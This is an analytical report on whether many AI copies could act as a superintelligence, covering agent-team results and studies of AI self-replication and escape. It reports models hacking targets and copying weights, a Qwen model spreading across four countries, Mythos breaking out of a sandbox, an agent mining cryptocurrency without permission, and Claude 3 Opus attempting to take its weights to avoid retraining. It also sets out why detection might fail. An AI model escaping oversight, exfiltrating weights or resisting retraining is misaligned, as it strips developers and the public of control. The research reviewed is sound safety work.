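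Anthropic already sells a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A customer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between faster instances and more of them.

Shared learning is the least complete of the six. In a large training run, many groups of chips hold copies of the same model and process different data. The training program averages the resulting changes and applies them to every copy, so each one benefits from all the data. Human teams cannot share learning this way. But a released model's weights normally stay fixed, so an instance that discovers something useful has to write it down for the others to read. Genewein and colleagues add that a recording of one agent's experience may not be enough to teach another agent to make good decisions, because watching an action reveals less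 about its effects than choosing it does.

### How many copies the training hardware could run

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained it can run a great many copies at once. A rough estimate of how many requires only the length of the training run and the number of tokens in the training data. Tokens are the words or fragments of words that language models process.

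1. Producing one token takes about 2N operations in a model with N weights, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition.
2. Training on one token takes about 6N operations: 2N to make a prediction and about 4N to work out how to adjust the weights. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND.
3. Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D. The hardware can produce about three times as many tokens as it trained on, in the time that training took. The size of the model cancels out.
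4. If D is 15 trillion, the hardware can produce 45 trillion tokens. Over a training run of 100 days, this is about 5.2 million tokens a second.
5. At 10 tokens a second for each copy, the hardware can run about 520,000 copies.

Each copy would write ten tokens a second, which is seven or eight English words and about three times as fast as people talk. The same hardware could in principle run 52,000 copies at 100 tokens a second.

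The true number could be a good deal lower. Chips work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train a model, because each token depends on the one before and the chips have to keep fetching the weights from memory. Every copy also needs memory for its own context, and long contexts need extra operations. Agents also use computing power to read files and logs. If a model has to make a hundred attempts at a hard problem to match one expert, 520,000 copies match about 5,000 experts. The calculation also assumes that the company uses every chip to run copies and none for experiments or customers. On the other hand, the number could be higher because the 6ND formula covers only the first stage of training. Developers who spend heavily on later stages need more hardware or more time, and extra hardware could run more copies.

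Holden Karnofsky's estimate in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* is much larger. He took his figures from Ajeya Cotra's report on the compute that a human-level system might need, choosing assumptions under which such a system arrives around 2036. Training takes 10^30 operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could instead use it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equivalent to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

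In the same units, 520,000 copies running for 100 days do about 143,000 years of work, roughly 2,200 times less than Karnofsky's total. The gap comes from the amount of training. At 10 tokens a second, a copy that uses 10^14 operations a second would have about 5 trillion weights. Spending 10^30 operations on training such a model would take 33 quadrillion tokens rather than 15 trillion. The conversion is artificial, because Karnofsky did not have a language model trained on ordinary text in mind, but it shows how much his total depends on training using vastly more computation than running the trained model.

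A more recent estimate falls between the two. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He bases this on the computing clusters companies are expected to have by about 2027, and notes that slow software or the physical world might limit the instances.

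All these counts are projections, and they would rise over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and more efficient methods cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. If this continued for five years, the money that pays for 520,000 copies today would pay for more than 500 million copies of an equally capable model. However, the number of copies of the most capable models could grow slowly or even fall, because each copy might need much more computing power.

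### Work that does not divide

Half a million copies would easily pass the DeepMind test for superintelligence by headcount. If each copy matched one expert, 520,000 copies would do more work in one year than 30,000 experts do in ten. This assumes that the copies can divide the work among themselves, but many jobs have steps that must wait for earlier ones.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of such steps. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence and n workers divide the rest perfectly, then:

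speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

However large n becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/s.

| Share done in sequence | Speed-up with 10 copies | With 1,000 copies | With 520,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

When a tenth of the job has to be done in sequence, a thousand copies finish it almost as fast as half a million would. In that case, faster copies help more than extra ones, because they also speed up the sequential thinking. But they cannot shorten the wait for a chemical reaction or a clinical trial.

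A factory can double its output by doubling its workers and machines, but two research teams that make the same discovery achieve no more than one would. The economist Phil Trammell describes this further problem in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), and gives the example of a robot factory trying to double its productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do this with today's tools, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such aids "parallelization technology" and argues that it limits how many researchers a project can use at any one time.

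The standard models of self-improvement leave out this limit. In them, doubling the number of AI researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand of them or a billion. Trammell's version produces the same result as the standard models if methods for dividing up research improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows. If the methods improve more slowly, an intelligence explosion takes longer, and if they improve slowly enough, progress settles at a faster but steady rate. Nobody has measured which of these applies. Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, since new instances can start with the same knowledge and need no years of training, but he thinks this would raise the limit once rather than remove it.

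### Mistakes that copies share

When many people guess a quantity, the average is usually better than a typical guess because some people guess too high and others too low. If their errors are independent, the average of 100 guesses has about a tenth the error of a single guess. If the errors have a correlation of r, the typical error of the average cannot fall below √r times that of a single guess, no matter how many guesses there are.

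For copies of one model, r can be very high. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested about 15 small models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. On the main set of problems, errors had a correlation of about 0.9 between two answers from the same model and about 0.6 between answers from two different models. Since the square root of 0.9 is about 0.95, even unlimited copies of one such model would reduce the typical error by only about 5%, compared with about 23% for unlimited different models.

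Larger models have shown the same tendency. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Greater accuracy may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

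Trammell suggests, for example, that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who spent years arguing with each other about it. He thinks developers could eventually overcome the problem, because they can retrain a neural network far more freely than anyone can change a human brain. A company might train its AI researchers differently so that they disagreed in useful ways.

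Shared mistakes also do less damage when something outside the group, such as a proof checker, can verify a correct answer. Shared blind spots then matter only if they keep every copy from finding that answer.

### What large agent teams have achieved

The most impressive results of 2026 from large teams come from work of this kind. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected that rewriting it in Lean would take years. Anthropic did it in 11 days with dozens of Claude agents, which wrote 13 million lines of code and used about 6 billion tokens. One researcher gave them occasional short instructions about which part to do next.

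The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after the researcher moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that breaks each statement into smaller ones and shows which are ready to prove. An agent could then prove one statement without knowing how much progress the others had made.

In November, Anthropic repeated the proof in 28.7 hours with 1,000 agents and no human direction. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers and the team tracked it in a shared database. The team was about nine times as fast as the earlier one and used a third as many tokens. But it ran on a newer model and started with 59 intermediate milestones and 47 proved results from the earlier project, so the gains did not come from the extra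 agents alone. Each agent produced about 19 tokens a second on average, the same order of magnitude as the 10 assumed in the copy count. The hardware in that calculation could have produced the output of about 270 such teams at once.

Axiom Math, an AI company, attempted a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the basic building blocks of symmetry, and the original proof covers roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. They found 34 notable places where the published argument needed changes, and the work produced a new result in group theory. The agents had more human help than those in Anthropic's projects. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues,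 lists 31 contributors and includes the initial blueprint they gave the agents.

Formal proof is close to ideal for a large team. A proof divides into thousands of statements, each agent can rely on the others' statements without reading their proofs, and Lean stops a mistake in one part from spreading to the rest. People had also already found these proofs. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, says that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's proof but a great deal about formalisation, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

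Teams of agents have also worked on unsolved problems. Awan (2026) reports in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* that OpenAI's agents reached their Navier–Stokes result in 88 hours, building on earlier human research. It is hard to tell how much the number of agents contributed without a comparison run by a single instance using the same amount of computing.

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, ran that kind of comparison on a smaller scale. They gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of 25 unfamiliar computer games with no instructions. Some copies worked alone, while others posted their discoveries in a shared folder. Teams of five solved 8.0% of the games on average, and it took 33 independent copies to do as well. Copies working alone failed one game in all 64 attempts, but teams of five solved it 65% of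 the time. When one copy in a team cleared a level, the others could see that its method worked and start from there.

Communication did not always help. With a small budget, independent copies did better because the benefits of teamwork did not yet outweigh the effort of coordinating. On a set of command-line tasks where agents could not easily tell which half-finished solution was best, two communicating agents did no better than two separate ones. On the games, a better model helped more than a few extra copies of a weaker one. The teams of five never solved 21 of the 25 games, while a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, now solves the whole set easily.

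Teams of agents do worse than a single agent on some tasks. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. The best teams did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where different agents could look into different questions. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so messages between agents used up tokens that could have gone into the task. A superintelligence with spare hardware could avoid this by giving every copy a full budget, but each step of the plan would still depend on the one before.

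The gains from adding agents to a small team do not reliably continue as the team grows. According to *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), earlier studies found that performance can level off or fall with more agents, because the agents repeat one another's work and spend more effort on coordination. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam concludes that extra agents mainly add speed and help much less with harder problems. He points out that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. A shortage of chips for experiments could explain part of that gap.

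Naam's conclusion fits most of the evidence, although the game that only teams could solve is an exception. Better organisation could also change the results. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026), from the software company Cursor, compared an older and a newer system in which agents built a database program from scratch. The newer system coordinated the agents better and reached similar quality at a fraction of the cost. No one has tested a team of anywhere near half a million, so the claim that this many copies of a human-level system would amount to a superintelligence remains speculative. It is most plausible for work that is easy to divide and can be checked quickly and reliably.

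### Whether copies would act as one

Karnofsky's argument about hundreds of millions of copies assumes that they will cooperate. One reason to expect this is that copies can predict one another. *Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI* suggests that they might be capable of "superrational" cooperation. Suppose two exact copies in identical situations must each decide, without communicating, whether to help the other at some loss to itself. Both will decide the same way, so either both help or neither does. If both are better off when both help, each has a reason to help.

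This reasoning is strongest at the moment of copying. After a month in which one copy has worked on chemistry and the other on contract law, they have different information and may no longer reach the same decision. They could still cooperate for ordinary reasons, such as both wanting a certain disease cured. But goals with the same wording can conflict. If each copy wants to keep itself running, the two become rivals as soon as there is only enough hardware for one.

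An instance of a current model gets its aims partly from its weights and partly from its context. If a company asks one instance to negotiate for a buyer and another for the seller, they will pursue opposite results despite having identical weights. Clearing both contexts removes these differences. It would not remove differences between copies that kept learning by changing their own weights, and each copy's values could gradually drift as well as its knowledge.

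Experiments with current models show that agents with the same weights do not always work well together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in groups of Claude agents. The agents worked together efficiently when one could treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They struggled more with long-lasting peers that had their own goals, when no agent was clearly in charge.

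Copies can also cooperate and still do badly as a group. In Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), 50 instances of GPT-6.1 Sol spent three hours in the computer game Minecraft, where they were told to build a thriving civilisation. Within 90 seconds they had cut down nearly every tree in reach. They accepted the agent listed first in their directory as leader, wrote rules, issued permits and sent about 5,900 messages. But they spent the run in crowded shelters, rationing food.

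Genewein and colleagues describe two ways in which a society of superintelligent systems might organise itself. One is a vast collective of nearly identical members that constantly share what they learn and cooperate closely, and the other is a changing mixture of very different specialists and generalists that compete and trade as in a market. Common goals would be easier to maintain in the collective, since regularly sharing updates to the weights would limit drift, but every member would keep the same blind spots. Training members to reason differently would help them catch one another's mistakes, but it would make it less certain that they still shared the same goals.

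## Copying itself to computers its developer does not control

The agent teams of 2026 ran on hardware that a company had set aside for them, and the company could stop them by switching it off. Many accounts of superintelligence assume that it could escape this control by spreading copies of itself across the internet. To do so, it would need four abilities:

1. It can copy files to another computer and start a program there.
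2. It can obtain its own weights.
3. It can find hardware that will run them.
4. Its copies can survive people's attempts to shut them down.

Evidence that a model can do one of these is not evidence that it can do the next. A model that copies files easily may be unable to reach the file that holds its own weights, and a copy that starts correctly may run for only an hour before someone notices it.

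The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* separately tests the abilities a model would need to copy itself to computers its developer does not control, using 86 tasks in 20 families. In 2025 the institute reported results for five leading models. The best of them had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine families on the hardest versions of the tasks. This standard is lenient, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts would meet it.

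The models were good at renting servers through cloud companies' websites and at handling cryptocurrency. They had trouble getting model weights past realistic defences and setting up copies that would keep running, and they failed the identity checks that financial firms use. The institute concluded that they posed no immediate threat. Success on every task would not have proved that they did, because no task required a model to combine all these skills.

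### Making a running copy

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the whole self-replication sequence in an easy setting. They asked 32 AI systems to create a working copy of themselves on a device they already had access to. The copy had to do everything the original could and keep running without it. Eleven systems succeeded in at least one of their ten trials. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion weights, small enough for a personal computer, to 70% for one with 123 billion.

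All the models were open-weight, meaning their developers had published the weights for anyone to download. Pan and colleagues chose them because a "copy" of a closed model would still send its questions to the developer's servers and stop working when the developer turned them off.

Critics replied that the task only involves moving a working installation from one place to another, which takes little more than basic command-line skill. A real escape might involve guessing how unfamiliar systems work, spreading one model over many chips and avoiding alarms. Ordinary computer viruses have also copied themselves for decades. The critics concluded that copying is not a dangerous threshold in itself, and that an AI system would have to spread better than a virus or do more once it arrived. These objections limit what follows from the result, but existing systems have still shown that they can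 copy files and start a program.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative", its lowest grade, because the two studies it reviewed had conflicting results. The studies conflict less than this suggests, because Pan's systems started with access to the target and to their own weights, while the models in RepliBench did worst at extracting weights and keeping copies running. The review also covered only models released up to mid-2025.

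An AI agent may copy itself without wishing to escape. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), researchers gave agents routine operations work on a cluster of machines, such as balancing the load on a service. More than half the models tried to replicate when the work put them under pressure. Starting another copy is often a sensible way to handle a heavy load, and these copies stayed on machines the operator controlled.

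### Breaking in first

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, told AI agents to break into target computers and install a copy of a model on them. It built each target with a single, easily exploited flaw, no defences and enough chips to run the copy. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

| Model | Weights it had to copy | Took control of the target | Made a working copy |
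|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 58% | 33% |

The 81% success rate that news coverage concentrated on measures how well Claude Opus 4.6 installs another company's model when told to. The Claude models copied the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They could not have copied their own weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. The 81% also leaves out four runs in which Opus 4.6 refused. With those included, it succeeded in 29 of 40 runs, or about 72%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which also had to copy Qwen, refused more often, and including its refusals lowers its success rate from 33% to 15%.

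The oldest Claude model took control of the target in all 36 runs, but it copied the weights across in only eight and got a copy working in two. Break-ins on these simple targets were already succeeding, so the rise in the share of runs with a working copy, from 6% to 81% in nine months, came from better installation.

The Qwen models copied themselves. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy breaking into the next target. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

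A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from computer to computer. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built one around a small open-weight model that runs on a single chip, then released it on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws. In 15 week-long runs, it copied itself to an average of 62% of the network. Only machines with a suitable chip ran the model, while weaker devices carried the rest of the program and sent requests to one of those machines. The human-written software around the model supplied specialist knowledge that the model lacked, so the experiment is better evidence of what a person could release than of what a small model could organise by itself.

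### Obtaining its own weights

When a closed model works as an agent, it runs on its developer's servers, but the commands it writes usually run on a separate machine. Full control of that machine would not give the model its weights. To get them, it would have to break into the developer's systems, persuade someone with access to help, or misuse access it already had. Misuse of existing access becomes more important as companies use models to write training code and run experiments, because some of that work takes place on or close to the systems that store the weights.

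The largest models are also harder to copy because of their size. Some may have more than 5 trillion weights, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). Palisade's larger Qwen model has 122 billion weights in a file of about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per weight. At that rate, 5 trillion weights would fill about 5,000 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the Qwen file would take 16 minutes to send and the 5-trillion-weight file 11 hours. If the developer allowed only one gigabyte an hour to leave the machines that hold the weights, sending the 5-trillion-weight file would take about seven months.

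None of this protects an open-weight model, because its weights are already public. In some of Palisade's runs, agents downloaded Qwen's weights from a public website without being prompted to, instead of copying them from the first machine.

A superintelligence would be better than today's models at finding a flaw in the developer's security or winning over an employee. But its weights would probably be the most closely guarded in the world, and its developer could use other AI systems to guard them. We can only speculate about which side would win. The superintelligence might not need to copy its weights, since it could instead train a smaller model to imitate it. Air and colleagues mention this method, called distillation, as a way around the problem. The smaller model would probably be less capable, and the original would have difficulty passing on its goals to it.

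### Chips and running costs

The weights are useless without hardware that can hold them in memory. Air and colleagues give rental prices for the chips that ran their two Qwen models. The last row of the table below uses their price per chip to estimate the rental price for a model with 5 trillion weights, assuming one byte per weight and 80 gigabytes of memory per chip.

| Model size | Chips needed | Rent per hour | Rent per year |
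|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion weights | One A100 | $1–2 | $9,000–18,000 |
| 122 billion weights | Two H100s | $5–8 | $44,000–70,000 |
| 5 trillion weights | At least 63 H100s | $160–250 | $1.4–2.2 million |

One such installation could run many instances at once, which lowers the cost per instance. But the 63 chips have to sit close together with very fast connections between them, which in practice requires a data centre.

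A system that rents chips needs money and often has to pass an identity check. Stolen chips cost the thief nothing, but their owner pays for the electricity and loses the use of expensive equipment, and so has good reason to investigate. Only a small share of internet-facing servers also have suitable chips, and Air and colleagues think that finding ones an agent can reach and break into is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

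The Decoder reports that in Palisade's public simulator, which assumes an unlimited supply of targets, Claude Opus makes 13,000 copies of itself in twelve hours. If each copy needed two H100 chips, as the larger Qwen model does, the agents would have to find and break into machines with a total of 26,000 H100s in that time.

Small models can run on far more computers than large ones. Qwen3.6-27B can run on a high-end gaming graphics card. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), two Anthropic researchers used even cheaper hardware. They divided a model with 26 billion weights among 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, and it ran, though slowly.

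In a separate experiment, Zhou and Freeman put a worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to resemble Android devices. The worm, using the open-weight model GLM-5.2, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. GLM-5.2 is much too big to run on a handful of Android TV boxes. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. No model in these experiments was both small enough for such devices and capable enough to spread by itself. Zhou and Freeman projected from the past rate of improvement that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

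Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, said the experiment "was engineered to succeed", according to Nolan. He objected that the researchers' own software had launched the models, that the models had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. These objections also apply to the projection, because a small model that matched GLM-5.2 on this test would still have to get past the passwords on real devices.

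A superintelligence might need as much hardware as today's largest models, or much more. In that case, it could at first run only in large data centres, whose owners know what hardware they have. This could change quickly. The DeepMind researchers estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, which would be at least 64-fold in three years. If the number of chips needed fell at the same rate, a model that needs 63 chips today would need about one. This is a projection, and part of the fall would come from newer chips that are scarce at first.

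### Surviving attempts to shut it down

A population of copies grows only if each copy, on average, produces more than one working successor before someone shuts it down. Suppose each copy tries to make a new copy once an hour and lasts ten days, the median time that Air and colleagues cite for companies to detect an intrusion. It gets 240 attempts, so the population grows if more than one in 240 succeeds. Palisade's agents succeeded far more often than that, but on targets designed to be easy. If one attempt in a thousand succeeded, each copy would have to last more than about six weeks for the population to grow.

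Copies of a large model would probably not last as long as a typical intruder, because they move very large files, keep chips busy and scan networks for new targets, all of which defenders can see. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos cannot feasibly replicate itself at present because of the resources involved. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

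According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, thinks the world is rapidly approaching the point where no one could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. His colleagues' paper gives reasons why detection might fail. Companies that work with AI move large models around every day, so the traffic from a copy may look normal. The agents also varied their transfer methods and settings between runs, leaving no fixed pattern to search for. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, much less than most security teams need to respond.

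No experiment has shown whether copies could survive a determined effort to shut them down, because none of the targets had defenders. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out anything that would help their worm hide, and nobody was trying to remove it. The claim that copies could survive such an effort is therefore speculative for every kind of model.

Self-copying is most plausible for small models that can run on household devices. Many of these devices have weak security, nobody monitors them, and no company could switch them all off. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double only every few days. At one doubling every three days, the model would take two months to spread from one device to a million. That gives defenders time to act, but if they didn't, they would have a million devices to clean. The copies could also improve as they spread. When small models left notes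 for later copies, their success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, with no change to the weights.

For now, the models that are easiest to hide are also the weakest. A model that runs slowly on 15 TV boxes could be a lasting nuisance, but it could not do the research that makes superintelligence important, which requires hardware that is hard to use in secret. A superintelligence would avoid this trade-off if it could fit most of its ability into a small model, or if it could keep a data centre's owner from noticing or objecting. People defending against it could look for very large, unexplained uses of chips and electricity, which ordinary malware rarely causes.

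### Incidents outside replication tests

None of these studies documents a case in which an AI system took its own weights out of its developer's control and kept running elsewhere. The closest incidents in the studies and press coverage each involved only part of that process. Anthropic's Mythos found and exploited real security flaws to break out of a sandbox, a restricted environment for testing, but it did not move any weights. In December 2025, scientists linked to Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. The agent used someone else's hardware to do this, but did not run a copy of itself there.

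Air and colleagues also cite an AI Security Institute report that success in the institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and that there were no spontaneous attempts. Other researchers have induced attempts by changing a model's circumstances. After they trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, it tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. These were controlled tests, so they are evidence of the model's inclination but not of its ability to get past Anthropic's real security.

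Anthropic and OpenAI have given replication a smaller role in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy once required stronger safeguards for any model that could replicate autonomously. In 2024 the company made this ability a checkpoint rather than a trigger for those safeguards, and in 2026 it removed the ability from the policy's thresholds. OpenAI moved replication from the abilities it tracks to those it only researches, so a high score no longer delays a release.

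## Reallocating and acquiring computing power

Escaped copies of an AI system would have to find their own hardware. A system that stayed with its developer would already be running on one of the world's largest collections of chips, and might gain more by getting a bigger share of it than by escaping. Control of computing power could mean choosing how much computation to spend on a problem, deciding how a data centre divides its capacity among jobs, or using capacity that nobody assigned to the system.

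| Ability | Example | Who decides in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting effort | Reasoning about a proof for an hour instead of a minute | The user picks a level, and the model decides when to stop within it |
| Sharing capacity | Interrupting one training job to make room for another | Staff set priorities, and scheduling software applies them |
| Taking unassigned capacity | Running a private project on chips meant for training | The owner, who has not agreed to it |

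A system can have one of these abilities without the others. A model that can determine exactly how long to think about a proof may be unable to cancel someone else's training run. Buying compute is a separate way to acquire it, because the seller agrees to the sale.

### Effort on a single problem

A language model reasons by writing out intermediate steps, so it can apply more computation to a problem by writing more tokens before it answers. The extra tokens let it try other approaches and check its work.

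Users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models can choose among effort settings. The highest for a single instance is max, while ultra runs four instances in parallel by default. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that extra computation improved results by varying amounts. In a test of turning real software flaws into working attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 24.9% of tasks with a two-hour limit and 33.7% with a six-hour limit. On a test of command-line work, four instances scored 91.9%, compared with 88.8% for one. On a collection of professional tasks, Sol's best score was only 1.7 points above its score at medium effort.

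More reasoning time can partly make up for a weaker model. OpenAI tells developers that its cheaper GPT-5.6 models, given more time to reason, often perform about as well as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. But extra reasoning does not always help. Izzy Miller, head of AI research at the software company Hex, got the best results from GPT-5.6 at low effort, where it identified missing data and did not follow false leads.

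Suppose a system has 590 units of computation for 100 problems, of which 90 need one unit each and ten need 50 each. If it divides the units equally, each problem gets 5.9 and the ten hard ones go unsolved. If it can tell which problems are hard, it can solve all 100 with the same 590 units. Existing models already show this ability by varying their effort, though only with computation that a user or developer has allowed. A superintelligence would probably judge difficulty better, but the difficulty of an open problem often can't be known until someone solves it.

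### Sharing a data centre

Inside a data centre, scheduling software decides which machine runs each job and which jobs to interrupt when chips run short. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers how one AI developer trains its models, describes a scheduler that takes chips from other jobs when a higher-priority job needs them. It chooses which jobs to stop so as to lose as little work as possible. It does this without human approval, but it does not set the jobs' priorities.

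AI has improved the rules that such software follows. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that found better chip circuits, has language models propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically and builds on the best ones. Google applied it to Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines across its data centres. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processor cores are still free, and those cores are then useless until a job finishes. AlphaEvolve found a short formula that gives each suitable machine a penalty:

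penalty = c + m + m/c + c/m

Here c is the share of the machine's free cores that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Other things being equal, Borg picks the machine with the lowest penalty. The last two terms are smallest when c and m are equal, so the formula favours machines where the job would take equal shares of the free cores and free memory.

For example, a job might need 2 cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the penalty is 3. Another has 20 cores and 16 gigabytes free, so c is 0.1, m is 0.5 and the penalty is 5.8. The job goes to the first machine because its penalty is lower. A second job like it would use up exactly what that machine has left. Two such jobs on the other machine would use all the free memory and leave 16 cores idle.

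According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), this rule had been running for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to split up a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, Google's main language model. That operation became 23% faster, but it was a small part of training, so total training time fell by only 1%.

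These gains are small compared with the growth in hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate, a company adds 0.7% to its computing power in less than two days.

Google's engineers also kept control of the process. They wrote the scoring method, which ran past workloads through a simulator of the data centres. They tested the new rule on workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen before deciding to use it everywhere. They preferred a formula they could read to a neural network trained for the same task. Google now sells AlphaEvolve to other companies, which keep similar control. The customer supplies a starting program and the code that scores each new version (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on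 Google Cloud*). A director at JetBrains, a software company and customer, says that its engineers still decide what to release.

Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve in designing its AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The system also found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory in two days, work that had previously taken people months. This update has no newer figure for scheduling.

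OpenAI has given a model, Sol, a more continuous role. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) explains that Sol helps OpenAI's staff analyse live traffic, test new ways of distributing users' requests among machines and constantly adjust the rules for doing so. Sol also rewrote the low-level programs that run on the chips. This and other work on those programs cut the cost of serving models by 20%. If the saving came entirely from using fewer chips, the same number of chips as before could serve 25% more requests.

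These are the companies' own figures, but they are good evidence that AI can improve how a data centre uses its capacity. None of these systems decided which jobs mattered most. A superintelligence with the authority to set priorities could change much more, and how much it would gain depends on how companies use their compute now.

### How AI companies divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on running models for users. Only about 10% of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, training unreleased models and other research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their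 spending when they went public.

| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The OpenAI estimate is rough. The total comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of the year were projections. For GPT-4.5, Epoch assumed a run of 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 chips, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. These ranges put the cost of the run between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion. Denain and Wu add that the table measures spending, and that final runs account for a larger share of the computation because experiments leave chips idle more often.

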